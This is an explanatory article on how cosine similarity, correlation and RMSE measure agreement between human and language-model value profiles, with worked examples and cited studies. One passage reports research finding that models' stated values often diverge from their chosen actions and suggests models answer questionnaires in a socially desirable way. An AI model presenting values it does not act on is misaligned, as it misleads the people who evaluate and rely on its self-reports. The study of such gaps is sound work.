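# Cosine similarity and magnitude error as measures of agreement between human and model value profiles

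## Value profiles and the ways two of them can agree

A value profile is a list of scores showing how important each of several values is to a person, a group or a language model. Psychologists have long built such profiles from questionnaires. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models and compare each model's profile with a human reference profile, usually the mean profile of a sample of respondents.

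Cosine similarity measures directional similarity, or whether the same values score high and low in the human and model profiles, regardless of the overall size of the scores. Root mean square error (RMSE) measures magnitude error, or how far apart the matching scores are in points on the rating scale. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a claim that a model "matches human values" means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

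### From answers to scores

Much of this research is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A profile has one axis for each value it scores, so a Schwartz profile has ten. In the 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), described in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), respondents read short portraits of fictional people and rate on a six-point scale how much each one resembles them. Identifying with someone who wants money and expensive things, for example, raises a respondent's score for power. Each value has three to six portraits, and its score is the mean of their ratings. There is also a 21-item version and a revised 57-item version with 19 narrower values.

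The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a different theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, in which moral judgement draws on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The standard form has 30 scored items, six per foundation. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone suffered, is to their judgements of right and wrong. For the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. Averaging the scores for each foundation gives a profile with five axes.

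People use rating scales differently. One respondent answers 5 or 6 to almost everything and another rarely goes above 4, yet they may have the same priorities. The usual PVQ scoring therefore subtracts each respondent's mean rating over all items from each of their value scores. *AI and My Values* (2026) does this with the 57-item version, and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) likewise expresses the profiles of 959 US respondents relative to each person's own average. Profile centring subtracts the mean of a profile's value scores from each of those scores. This mean equals the mean over all items in the 57-item version, because every value has three items, but the two differ slightly in the 40-item version, where universalism has six items and power only three.

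A profile does not have to come from a values questionnaire. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) builds ten-value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and uses the votes of five language models to decide which Schwartz values each question reflects. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity, though some readers would have chosen other values. The name of each axis in a profile is only as reliable as the link between that value and the questions assigned to it.

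A language model receives the questionnaire items as prompts. Its answers shift with the wording of the instructions and with the order of the items or answer options, so one pass is not enough. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave the 40-item PVQ to ten models in five prompt wordings, with ten runs per wording and a new item order each time, and averaged the results. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) presented the 40 portraits independently, in random order, and repeated the procedure 50 times. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ran the answer scale once from high to low and once from low to high and took the mean. A model's profile therefore averages repeated answers from one system, unlike the human reference profile, which averages the answers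 of different people who each answered once.

### Elevation, scatter and shape

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, in *r p and other coefficients of pattern similarity* (1949), proposed splitting the information in a profile into level, scatter and shape. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser adopted this division in 1953 but called level "elevation". *Person-Target Profiling* (Barrett, 2003) gives their formulas. In an invented example with three axes, a human sample averages 4.8 for benevolence, 4.2 for self-direction and 2.4 for power on a scale from 1 to 6.

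Elevation is the mean of the scores across the axes, in this case 3.8. Scatter is their standard deviation across the axes. The three scores deviate from 3.8 by 1.0, 0.4 and −1.4; the mean of the squared deviations is 1.04, and its square root, 1.02, is the scatter. Shape is the remainder, the deviations divided by the scatter: 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. Together the three components rebuild every score exactly:

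$$x_i = \text{elevation} + \text{scatter} \times \text{shape}_i$$

Definitions of scatter and shape vary. Cronbach and Gleser's scatter is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of axes, which would make it 1.77 in the example. The plain standard deviation has the advantage of not growing merely because a questionnaire has more values. *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) defines shape by the rank order of the scores alone, so a profile with three axes has six possible shapes and one with ten axes has 3,628,800. Under this definition, 4.8, 4.2, 2.4 and 4.8, 2.5, 2.4 have the same shape, although self-direction is close to the top in the first profile and close to the bottom in the second. Cronbach and Gleser's definition of shape, which is used below, distinguishes these profiles.

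Barrett shows how much elevation and scatter matter by comparing two 12-scale profiles that have practically the same shape. Their Pearson correlation, which ignores elevation and scatter, is 0.99. An intraclass correlation that also counts absolute differences is only 0.35. It rises to 0.79 when Barrett removes the difference in elevation, and to 0.99 when he also removes the difference in scatter.

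Some methods of data collection fix two of the components in advance. In a Q-sort, respondents sort statements into piles, and the researcher decides how many statements each pile must hold. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses a Q-sort of 140 value statements for both people and models, with Schwartz's 19 values as the main coordinates and the moral foundations as a supplementary description. The fixed piles force trade-offs and put both sides on the same scale. They also give every respondent the same mean and variance over the statements, so a Q-sort cannot reveal whether a model rates everything higher than people do. Warrington (1953), in *The Comparative Efficiency of Three Test Designs for Measuring Similarity Between Persons*, reports that Cronbach and Gleser had already warned that this can destroy information.

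### Two formulas and four model profiles

In *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024) began with 88 measures for comparing profiles and kept 43 after discarding duplicates and unsuitable ones. When they applied these to five sets of emotion ratings, the measures fell into one cluster based on differences between scores, one based on products of scores, and a miscellaneous remainder. RMSE is by construction a difference measure, and cosine similarity is a product measure.

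Let $h_i$ be the human score on axis $i$, $m_i$ the model's score on the same axis, and $k$ the number of axes. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(h,m) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies the two profiles' scores on each axis, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each profile. A profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. If each profile is drawn as an arrow from the zero point, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It equals 1 when one profile is a positive multiple of the other and −1 when the arrows point in opposite directions. When all scores are positive, as on a scale from 1 to 6, it is always above 0.

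RMSE is

$$\text{RMSE}(h,m) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(m_i-h_i)^2}$$

Magnitude error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two profiles across all axes. It is measured in scale points and is 0 only when the profiles are identical. On a scale from 1 to 6, it cannot exceed 5.

The table compares four invented model profiles with the human profile above, using both measures. The first model has the same shape and scatter as the human profile but scores every value one point higher. The second has the same shape and elevation, but the gaps between values are 1.5 times as large. The third swaps the human scores for benevolence and power. The fourth gives every value the same score.

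| Profile | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Cosine similarity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.8 | 4.2 | 2.4 | | |
| Higher | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Stretched | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.993 | 0.51 |
| Reordered | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 0.876 | 1.96 |
| Flat | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.966 | 1.02 |

Cosine similarity barely changes for the higher and stretched profiles. It drops to 0.876 for the reordered profile, but a reader who did not know that power ranks first in the model's profile might still take this for good agreement. The flat profile scores 0.966 even though it ranks no value above another.

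RMSE responds to all four kinds of difference, most strongly to the change of order, but it does not distinguish between them. The higher profile and the flat one have almost the same error, 1.00 and 1.02, even though the higher profile preserves the human priorities perfectly and the flat one has no priorities. The stretched profile has the lowest error of the four, although it exaggerates every gap between values.

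Similar conflicts occur in real data. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares models' and people's answers in a survey experiment on affordable housing. These are survey responses, not value profiles, but the measures work the same way. Gemma 2 had the highest correlation with the human means, 0.796, but an RMSE of 0.638. Phi had the lowest RMSE, 0.384, with a somewhat lower correlation of 0.747. The conflict was starkest for OLMo, whose answers were off by only 0.403 points on average (the mean absolute error) but had essentially no correlation with the human pattern (−0.011).

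### Rating scales without a natural zero

The PVQ and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire both offer six answers. Researchers usually number the first set from 1 to 6 and the second from 0 to 5, but both numberings are arbitrary conventions. The emotion ratings in Carlier and colleagues' data run from 0 to 100, 0 to 6, 1 to 7 or 1 to 9, depending on the study. Zero kilograms means no weight, but the lowest point on most rating scales is only the lowest available answer, so a score of 4 does not mean twice as much importance as a score of 2. Schwartz's older Value Survey comes closer to having a meaningful zero. Its scale runs from −1, for a value opposed to the respondent's own, through 0, for a value of no importance, to 7.

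Distances between profiles don't depend on the number at which the scale starts. Budescu points out that one can add the same constant to all scales to make the lower limit zero, and he does so only to simplify the arithmetic. Such a shift can change cosine similarity, however, because it compares the directions of arrows drawn from the zero point. If the example's scale ran from 0 to 5, the same answers would produce scores one point lower throughout the table. Every RMSE would stay the same, but the cosine similarity of the reordered profile would fall from 0.88 to 0.78.

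### Stated values and behaviour

For stated profiles, both measures compare only questionnaire answers, so agreement on either one is not evidence that a model acts on the values in its profile. *STONIC* (2026) notes that PVQ-type questionnaires infer priorities from responses and do not observe values directly. A model can also recognise a value in a text without preferring it.

Several studies have tested the connection between models' stated values and their actions, all on models from 2025 or earlier. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 Schwartz values in 132 settings (12 countries by 11 social topics), then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall alignment rate, but its choice contradicted its statement in about 15% of cases.

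Song and colleagues compared questionnaire profiles with a measure closer to everyday use. They took real user queries, each with several candidate replies that earlier research on human raters had linked to particular values, and calculated the probability that the model assigned to each reply. Across eight open models, the ranking of values from these probabilities had an average rank correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from the 40-item PVQ. Two versions of the PVQ correlated at 0.74 with each other, so noise in the questionnaires probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation. Song and colleagues think that a model can tell which value a portrait describes and answer in the socially desirable way. The correlations for individual models ranged from −0.08 to 0.72, so no single correction would work for all of them.

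People's choices don't fully match their stated values either. Huang and colleagues gave dilemmas from Reddit to their ten models and to 47 people who had also completed the PVQ. Each dilemma had four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between stated values and chosen actions was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Yet the average human and average model profiles agreed closely on the questionnaire (0.91) and even more closely in the dilemmas (0.99). No one could have predicted the agreement in the dilemmas from the questionnaire alone, because stated values and choices were only weakly correlated in both groups. Picking one of four written options in someone else's dilemma is also different from acting in a real situation.

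## What cosine similarity and correlation detect and miss

Huang and colleagues report agreement of 0.91 and 0.99 between their average human and model profiles. Interpreting values this close to 1 requires knowing which coefficient produced them and where its zero point is. On raw ratings from 1 to 6, a model whose priorities are the exact opposite of people's can have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

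### Multiplying and adding

Cosine similarity can be high even when a model ranks values in the reverse of the human order. Suppose people rate three values 6, 5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model rates them 4, 5 and 6. Multiplying the matching scores gives 24, 25 and 24, which add up to 73. The squared scores in each profile add up to 77, so each profile has a length of √77. Dividing 73 by the product of the two lengths, 77, gives a cosine similarity of 0.95.

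Halving all the model's scores, to 2, 2.5 and 3, halves both the sum of the products and the length of the model's profile. These changes cancel out, so the cosine stays at 0.95. Multiplying the scores by any other positive number also leaves the cosine unchanged.

Adding a constant, unlike multiplying by a positive one, can change the cosine. If the model's scores are all three points lower, at 1, 2 and 3, the order of its values and the gaps between them stay the same, but the cosine falls to 0.85. If they are one point higher, at 5, 6 and 7, it rises to 0.96. When profiles are drawn as arrows, multiplication changes an arrow's length but not its direction, while adding a positive constant turns it towards the diagonal line on which all scores are equal. Numbering the answers from 101 to 107 would bring both arrows so close to that diagonal that their cosine would be 0.9999.

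This sensitivity to the mean also affects measurements in other fields. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) compares the internal activations of image-recognition networks. Its cosine-based similarity scores correlated with the size of the activations at 0.63, and its Pearson-based scores at only 0.11. *Extraction and integration of genetic networks from short-profile omic datasets* (2019) generated sets of 300 artificial profiles with ten features each. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation disagreed more often when more of the profiles had means far from zero.

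### One formula with three zero points

R Documentation's *Matrix and profile congruences and distances*, a manual page for the statistics language R, presents several coefficients as one formula with different zero points. Each version subtracts a number from every score and then calculates the cosine. Subtracting zero gives the raw cosine. Subtracting the midpoint of the scale gives a coefficient that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1969. Subtracting each profile's own mean (profile centring) gives the Pearson correlation.

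| Zero point | Human scores | Model scores | Cosine similarity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero of the numbering | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.95 | 1.63 |
| Midpoint of the scale, 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| Each profile's mean, 5 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1.00 | 1.63 |

The same six answers therefore show near-perfect agreement, weak agreement or complete opposition, depending on the number subtracted. RMSE stays the same because each version subtracts the same number from both profiles. In the last row, this happens only because both example profiles have a mean of 5. When the means differ, centring each profile on its own mean also changes RMSE.

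The choice of zero point determines what the sign of a score means. With the midpoint as zero, the sign shows whether the score is above or below neutral. In the example, neither profile goes below neutral, and this shared approval keeps the cosine above 0. With the profile's own mean as zero, the sign shows whether a value ranks above or below that profile's average, which is what "priority" usually means in Schwartz's theory. The zero of the numbering has no such meaning on most rating scales.

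Cohen chose the midpoint because the direction of some scales is arbitrary, as when a personality test can score either extraversion or introversion. In his illustration, included on the manual page, two people rate five items on a six-point scale. Their Pearson correlation is 0.67. Reversing one item for both people changes it to −0.37, while the midpoint version stays at 0.49 (all three figures calculated from the listed ratings). Reversal rarely matters for Schwartz's values, which have a fixed direction from unimportant to important, but it does matter for profiles whose axes run between two opposed positions.

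### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of centred profiles. Centring removes any constant added to a profile, and cosine similarity does not change when a profile is multiplied by a positive constant. Pearson correlation therefore measures only shape and does not depend on elevation or scatter. As *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) explains, Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so any change that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

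The table shows the three coefficients for each of the four invented models from the previous section. The human reference profile is again 4.8 for benevolence, 4.2 for self-direction and 2.4 for power. The table also gives each raw cosine as the angle between the two arrows.

| Model profile | Raw cosine | Angle | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.999 | 3° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stretched | 0.993 | 7° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
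| Reordered | 0.876 | 29° | −0.85 | −1.00 |
| Flat | 0.966 | 15° | undefined | undefined |

Centring the profiles reveals the reordered model's poor match to the human profile, despite its fairly high raw cosine. However, neither correlation distinguishes the higher and stretched models from a perfect copy of the human profile.

Spearman correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between values. The profile 4.8, 2.5, 2.4 from the previous section has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the human profile but a Pearson correlation of only 0.72. Spearman correlation doesn't give extra weight to the top values either. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, Song and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.36 between the ranking from the 21-item PVQ and the ranking from reply probabilities. The same two rankings scored 0.97 on NDCG, a ranking measure that gives the top places the most weight, so they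 could agree on the leading values while differing in the order of the rest.

Studies that report a cosine may have calculated a correlation. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten US models with people from both countries, using the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about which actions are justifiable. They chose cosine similarity to measure relative importance, but recognised that a general tendency to rate high or low would distort it, so they standardised the ratings within each person and each model by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean turns the cosine into a Pearson correlation, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the result. They calculated this correlation over individual questions instead of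 value scores.

Similarity between individual people and the models then averaged about 0.21 on the first questionnaire and 0.43 on the second. These averages aren't comparable to raw cosines above 0.9, so the lower values don't by themselves show poor agreement. Individual people also differ from one another more than sample means do, which lowers the correlations further.

The kind of scale can guide the choice between these coefficients. Zegers and ten Berge (1983), in *Association Measures for Metric Scales*, argue that a coefficient should not change when a researcher transforms the scores in a way the scale allows. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero and allows a change of unit, such as from kilograms to pounds. For ratio scales they recommend the cosine, which psychologists also call Tucker's congruence coefficient. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also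 allows a change of zero point and calls for the Pearson correlation. Importance ratings have no true zero, so by this argument the raw cosine is the wrong choice for them.

The argument for Pearson isn't conclusive, however. People and models answer with the same six options, so arguably they share a unit and only the zero point is arbitrary. For such scales Zegers and ten Berge propose a "coefficient of additivity", twice the covariance of the two profiles divided by the sum of their variances. It ignores differences in elevation but not in scatter. The stretched model, which has a perfect Pearson correlation, scores 0.92 on it.

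### Why raw cosines cluster near 1

The effect of elevation on cosine similarity follows an exact formula. Write $E$ for a profile's elevation, $S$ for its scatter and $r$ for the Pearson correlation between the two profiles. Then

$$\cos(h,m)=\frac{E_hE_m+r\,S_hS_m}{\sqrt{E_h^2+S_h^2}\;\sqrt{E_m^2+S_m^2}}$$

In *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) prove an equivalent relation in different notation. The cosine's numerator contains one term for elevation and one for shape. On a rating scale, the elevation term is usually much larger than the shape term, and it is positive regardless of the two profiles' priorities.

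For two unrelated profiles $r$ is about 0, which leaves only the elevation term. If the scores are spread evenly between 1 and 6, their mean is 3.5 and their variance is $(6-1)^2/12$, or 2.08. The cosine is then approximately

$$\frac{3.5^2}{3.5^2+2.08}=\frac{12.25}{14.33}\approx 0.85$$

With ten axes, chance would typically move this result by about 0.05 in either direction. With the same mean and variance, a correlation of −1 gives a cosine of 0.71 and a correlation of 1 gives a cosine of 1, so the whole range from opposite to identical priorities fits into the top 0.29 of the cosine scale.

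Each value score averages several answers, so the scores tend to be closer together, which makes the compression worse. For two profiles with an elevation of 4 and a scatter of 0.7, unrelated priorities give a cosine of 0.97 and exactly opposite ones give 0.94. Only extreme answers produce a low cosine. If people gave half of the values a 6 and the other half a 1, and a model did the reverse, the cosine would be 0.32, the lowest possible on a scale from 1 to 6.

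Citation data behave differently. Egghe and Leydesdorff analysed which of 24 information scientists each of 279 papers had cited. Most entries were zero, so elevation was low compared with scatter, and a Pearson correlation of 0 corresponded to a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.22. They preferred cosine for such data, partly because of an earlier objection that adding papers that cite neither of two authors changes the Pearson correlation between them. The added zeros don't change the cosine because they add nothing to the products or lengths. In a values questionnaire, a shared low score is an actual answer, so cosine loses this advantage.

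Under the formula, no single cosine value can serve as a cut-off for "good" agreement in all cases. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a correlation of −0.68 when both profiles have an elevation of 4 and a scatter of 0.7, but to +0.68 when both have an elevation of 3.5 and a scatter of 1.5. A useful baseline is the cosine that a model would get by giving every value the same score. This baseline equals $E_h/\sqrt{E_h^2+S_h^2}$, so it depends only on the human profile. It is 0.966 for the human profile in the second table, and the reordered model falls below it.

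Converting cosines to angles makes differences between high cosines easier to judge. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, 0.95 is 18 degrees, 0.90 is 26 degrees and 0.85 is 32 degrees. The drop from 0.99 to 0.97 adds six degrees, while the drop from 0.52 to 0.50 adds little more than one, because for small angles the distance of the cosine from 1 grows with the square of the angle. The conversion does not remove the influence of elevation. The model with opposite priorities and a cosine of 0.94 is still only 20 degrees from the human profile.

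### Profiles that are almost flat

Pearson correlation is undefined for a completely flat profile, which has no shape. After profile centring, every score is 0, so the profile's length is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Software returns an error or a missing value. If a researcher drops these cases without reporting them, the results omit the finding that the model has no priorities.

Nearly flat profiles cause more trouble because their correlation can still be computed. Suppose a model scores benevolence 4.1, self-direction 4.0 and power 3.9. Its Pearson correlation with the human profile above is 0.96. On a second run it scores them 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, and the correlation is −0.96, although the RMSE between the two runs is only 0.16 points. The raw cosine falls only from 0.97 to 0.96, but only because elevation dominates it.

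*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), a study of methods for explaining neural networks, discusses this instability mathematically. It adds a small disturbance to a list of numbers and examines the correlation between the two versions. When the list has almost no variance, even a small disturbance can have a large effect. By a rough calculation, if random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points affects each value score, a profile whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point will correlate at about 0.98 with its noisy version. If the true standard deviation is 0.1 points, the expected correlation is only about 0.45.

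Song and colleagues' results include cases of this kind. They told models to adopt personas and measured how each value score moved relative to the model's own average. With the 21-item PVQ, the "male" persona left eight of Qwen3-30B's ten values unchanged, lowered conformity by 0.25 and raised power by 0.25. Each of those two scores is the average of four answers (two items, each asked with the answer scale in both directions), so a one-point change in a single answer can move the score by 0.25. Any correlation between this shift and the difference between men and women in human data would depend on two such changes.

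Spearman correlation is also sensitive to very small differences, because ranking turns a gap of 0.01 into a full step. Reporting each profile's scatter beside its correlation at least lets readers see when a direction depends on such differences.

### One extreme value

A score far from the profile's mean has a large influence on the Pearson correlation, because the formula multiplies deviations from the mean. Suppose people score five values 5.0, 4.8, 4.6, 4.4 and 1.2, and a model scores them 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0 and 1.2. The model reverses the order of the first four values, but its Pearson correlation with people is still 0.96. Both profiles put the last value far below the others, and it accounts for 78% of the sum of squared deviations in each. The Spearman correlation is 0, and without the last value both correlations are −1.

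In Schwartz profiles, power is the most likely value to play this role, since people usually rate it lowest. A high correlation may then reflect little more than the model also rating power lowest.

The effect can be much larger in data without an upper limit. *Classification and Powerlaws* (2009) gives an example of two highly skewed variables with a Pearson correlation of −0.155 and a cosine of 0.198. Taking logarithms, which shrinks the largest values most, raised the correlation to 0.800 and the cosine to 0.967. A six-point rating scale limits how far one score can stray, but the effect in the five-value example occurs within those limits.

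A simple check is to leave out one axis at a time and recalculate. If the correlation drops sharply without one axis, that axis accounted for most of the agreement. Haslett and colleagues did this for each moral foundation and each survey question to find which ones accounted for the models' greater similarity to Americans.

### Several profiles in one vector

Researchers who compare several pairs of profiles can join the human profiles into one vector and the model profiles into another, then calculate a single cosine. This weights each pair by the product of its two profiles' magnitudes, so the profiles with the largest magnitudes count the most.

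The persona shifts that Song and colleagues measured differ greatly in length. With the 40-item PVQ, the average shift across seven models has a length of 4.4 for the right-wing persona and 0.5 for the persona with a university education. These lengths and the cosines below are calculated from the published averages. If the shifts were joined into one vector, the right-wing shift would contribute about 80 times as much to the model vector's squared length as the university shift.

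A single cosine can also hide differences in agreement between the pairs. The cosine between the models' average shift and the corresponding human difference is 0.86 for the left-wing persona but only 0.11 for the university persona. Joining the two gives 0.53. Researchers use cosine to exclude size, but a joined cosine also depends on the relative sizes of the shifts. The models' left-wing shift is almost five times as long as their university shift, whereas the human left-wing difference is shorter than the human university difference. Because of this mismatch, the joined cosine would have been only 0.76 even if both shifts had pointed in exactly the human direction. Calculating a separate cosine for each pair avoids this problem.

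### Should researchers avoid Pearson correlation?

Carlier and colleagues recommend against using Pearson correlation to compare profiles and suggest more robust measures, such as Spearman correlation. They base this advice on the clustering study described earlier, and its strength depends on that study's methods.

Of the 88 measures, 12 were removed after a first inspection, mostly because they were duplicates or mirror images of other measures. Another 31 were removed because they too often gave missing or nearly infinite results, and two more because they returned a value of 1 for most pairs of profiles. The emotion ratings came from three studies of couples and two cross-cultural studies, the larger of which covered 9,300 students in 48 countries. Two measures were considered close if they ranked the pairs of profiles in a similar order.

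The cluster of product measures had subgroups for rank correlations, for cosine and its relatives, and for two specialised coefficients. Pearson correlation also belonged to this cluster, but it grouped with cosine only in the three studies of couples, not in the two cross-cultural studies. Carlier and colleagues conclude that Pearson correlation is very sensitive to characteristics of the data, which makes it difficult to interpret consistently.

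This evidence shows which measures resemble one another, but not whether Pearson correlation gave wrong answers, because the study had no independent record of which profiles were similar. The data preparation may explain part of the inconsistency. Before clustering, Carlier and colleagues subtracted the average for each emotion (axis centring), which removes the pattern that nearly everyone shares, but they did not subtract each profile's own mean (its elevation). Cosine and Pearson correlation then agree when the remaining elevation is small and diverge when it is large. A difference in remaining elevation between the data sets could therefore have made Pearson correlation diverge from cosine even if neither measure was at fault.

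Other researchers consider Pearson correlation's insensitivity to elevation and scatter a strength. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* uses the correlation to represent all other indices of profile agreement, because it does not depend on the units of measurement and usually performs nearly as well as the alternatives. *The Case for Using the Repeatability Coefficient When Calculating Test–Retest Reliability* warns about the same property. Paired scores can have a correlation of 1 without being equal, because they only need to lie on a straight line with a positive slope.

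Pearson correlation also has an exact role that Spearman correlation cannot take over. Lecture slides from the Personality Project, a website about personality research, split the squared distance between two profiles into level, scatter and pattern. In the notation used above, this becomes

$$\text{RMSE}^2=(E_m-E_h)^2+(S_m-S_h)^2+2S_mS_h(1-r)$$

The first term is the error from elevation, the second from scatter and the third from shape. For the profiles 6, 5, 4 and 4, 5, 6, the first two terms are 0 and the third is 2 × 0.667 × 2, or 2.67, whose square root is the RMSE of 1.63. The $r$ has to be the Pearson correlation, because with Spearman's coefficient the terms generally would not add up to the squared error.

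Measuring how much of a model's error comes from the shape of its profile therefore requires Pearson correlation. Carlier and colleagues' concern about robustness is still a good reason to calculate Spearman correlation as well. When the two correlations differ as widely as they do in the five-value example (0.96 and 0), the individual scores will usually show which axis is responsible.

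## What RMSE and other distance measures detect and miss

RMSE starts from the signed difference on each axis, which is the model's score minus the human score:

$$e_i = m_i - h_i$$

A positive difference means the model rates the value higher than people do. The flat model from the first section rates every value 3.8, so its differences from the human profile are −1.0 for benevolence, −0.4 for self-direction and +1.4 for power.

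Squaring these differences gives 1.00, 0.16 and 1.96. This removes the signs, so the squares no longer show that the model underrates benevolence and overrates power. Averaging them gives 1.04, which doesn't show which axes the error came from, or whether it was one large gap or several small ones. Taking the square root gives 1.02, which converts the error back to scale points without losing any more information.

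### Equal errors with opposite meanings

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares language models with 1,282 Norwegians who answered the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Norwegians averaged about 4.5 for both care and fairness, 3.6 for loyalty, 3.7 for authority and 3.3 for sanctity, which the study calls purity.

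Suppose one model scores half a point too high on care and fairness and half a point too low on the other three foundations. Its profile exaggerates the Norwegian priorities. Another model makes the same errors with the signs reversed. Its scores are 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 3.8, so they are nearly equal and authority is highest. Both models have an RMSE of exactly 0.5.

Reporting the signed error on each axis avoids this ambiguity. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 acts from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each act was described in one sentence and broke a moral or social rule. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. About 16 acts violated each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty), and 15 broke only a social norm. The human ratings came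 from an earlier survey of 416 Americans, according to Kirgis's slides for an earlier version of the study.

For each company and each foundation, Kirgis subtracted the mean human rating of an act, $h_j$, from each model rating of the same act, $m_j$, and averaged the results over all $n$ ratings:

$$\text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(m_j-h_j)$$

On average, the models rated care, fairness and liberty violations more severely than people did, and loyalty, authority and sanctity violations less severely. The largest difference was for loyalty, which OpenAI's models rated particularly leniently. For the five foundations included in both cases, the differences have the same signs as those of the exaggerated model above. Kirgis interprets them as a liberal slant, because American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on the other foundations. An RMSE over the same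 six averages would be just as large if every difference were reversed.

In a separate analysis that reduced all the ratings to two dimensions, larger and more capable models were further from the human sample for almost every company. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Kirgis also warns that a single survey is a weak baseline for general claims about alignment.

Signed errors can cancel out within an axis. If a model rates one loyalty violation a point too severely and another a point too leniently, the two errors average to 0. Reporting the mean absolute error over the individual questions alongside the mean signed error would reveal this.

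The sign of the errors also matters when every axis is off in the same direction. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral foundations questionnaire. They summarised the errors with the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences), which equals RMSE times the square root of the number of axes. In *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, Dolan (2026) reports that this distance was largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Only the signed errors show that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia.

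### Mean absolute error and the largest gap

Mean absolute error removes the signs without squaring:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|e_i|$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the number of axes. A two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap in the MAE, but four times as much in the mean square, whose square root is the RMSE. The table shows the effect for three invented models with ten values each.

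| Errors, ignoring sign | MAE | RMSE | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on all ten values | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 on five values, 0 on five | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 on nine values, 2.0 on one | 0.38 | 0.66 | 2.0 |

The last model ranks best by MAE and worst by RMSE. The rankings differ because squaring gives more weight to the model's one large gap, which makes up 53% of its total absolute error but 92% of its total squared error. RMSE is suitable when one serious departure from human values is worse than many slight ones, and MAE when only total disagreement matters.

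An exact relation makes it useful to report both:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the } |e_i|$$

RMSE and mean absolute error (MAE) are equal when every axis has the same absolute error, and RMSE is larger when the errors are uneven. For $k$ axes, RMSE is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times MAE, or about 3.2 times for ten axes, and it reaches that limit when all the error is on one axis. The ratio of RMSE to MAE shows how concentrated the error is, but not which axes it falls on.

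The largest single gap shows which value the two profiles differ on most, but leaves out the gaps on all the others. It also tends to grow with the number of values, since each one is another chance for a large error, so it is a poor way to compare results from a 10-value questionnaire with results from a 19-value one.

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) uses absolute differences to compare five models with 112 people in seven countries. Each person read about an AI assistant in one of four settings (healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public services) and rated whether it should align with each of 56 Schwartz values. The models answered the same questions in eight prompt wordings, and the researchers averaged their answers across the wordings. They also rescaled the ratings from the original −2 to 2 scale to a 0 to 1 scale. The "alignment distance" for a value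 is the absolute difference between the human and model scores in one combination of country and setting, or the average of these differences over several combinations.

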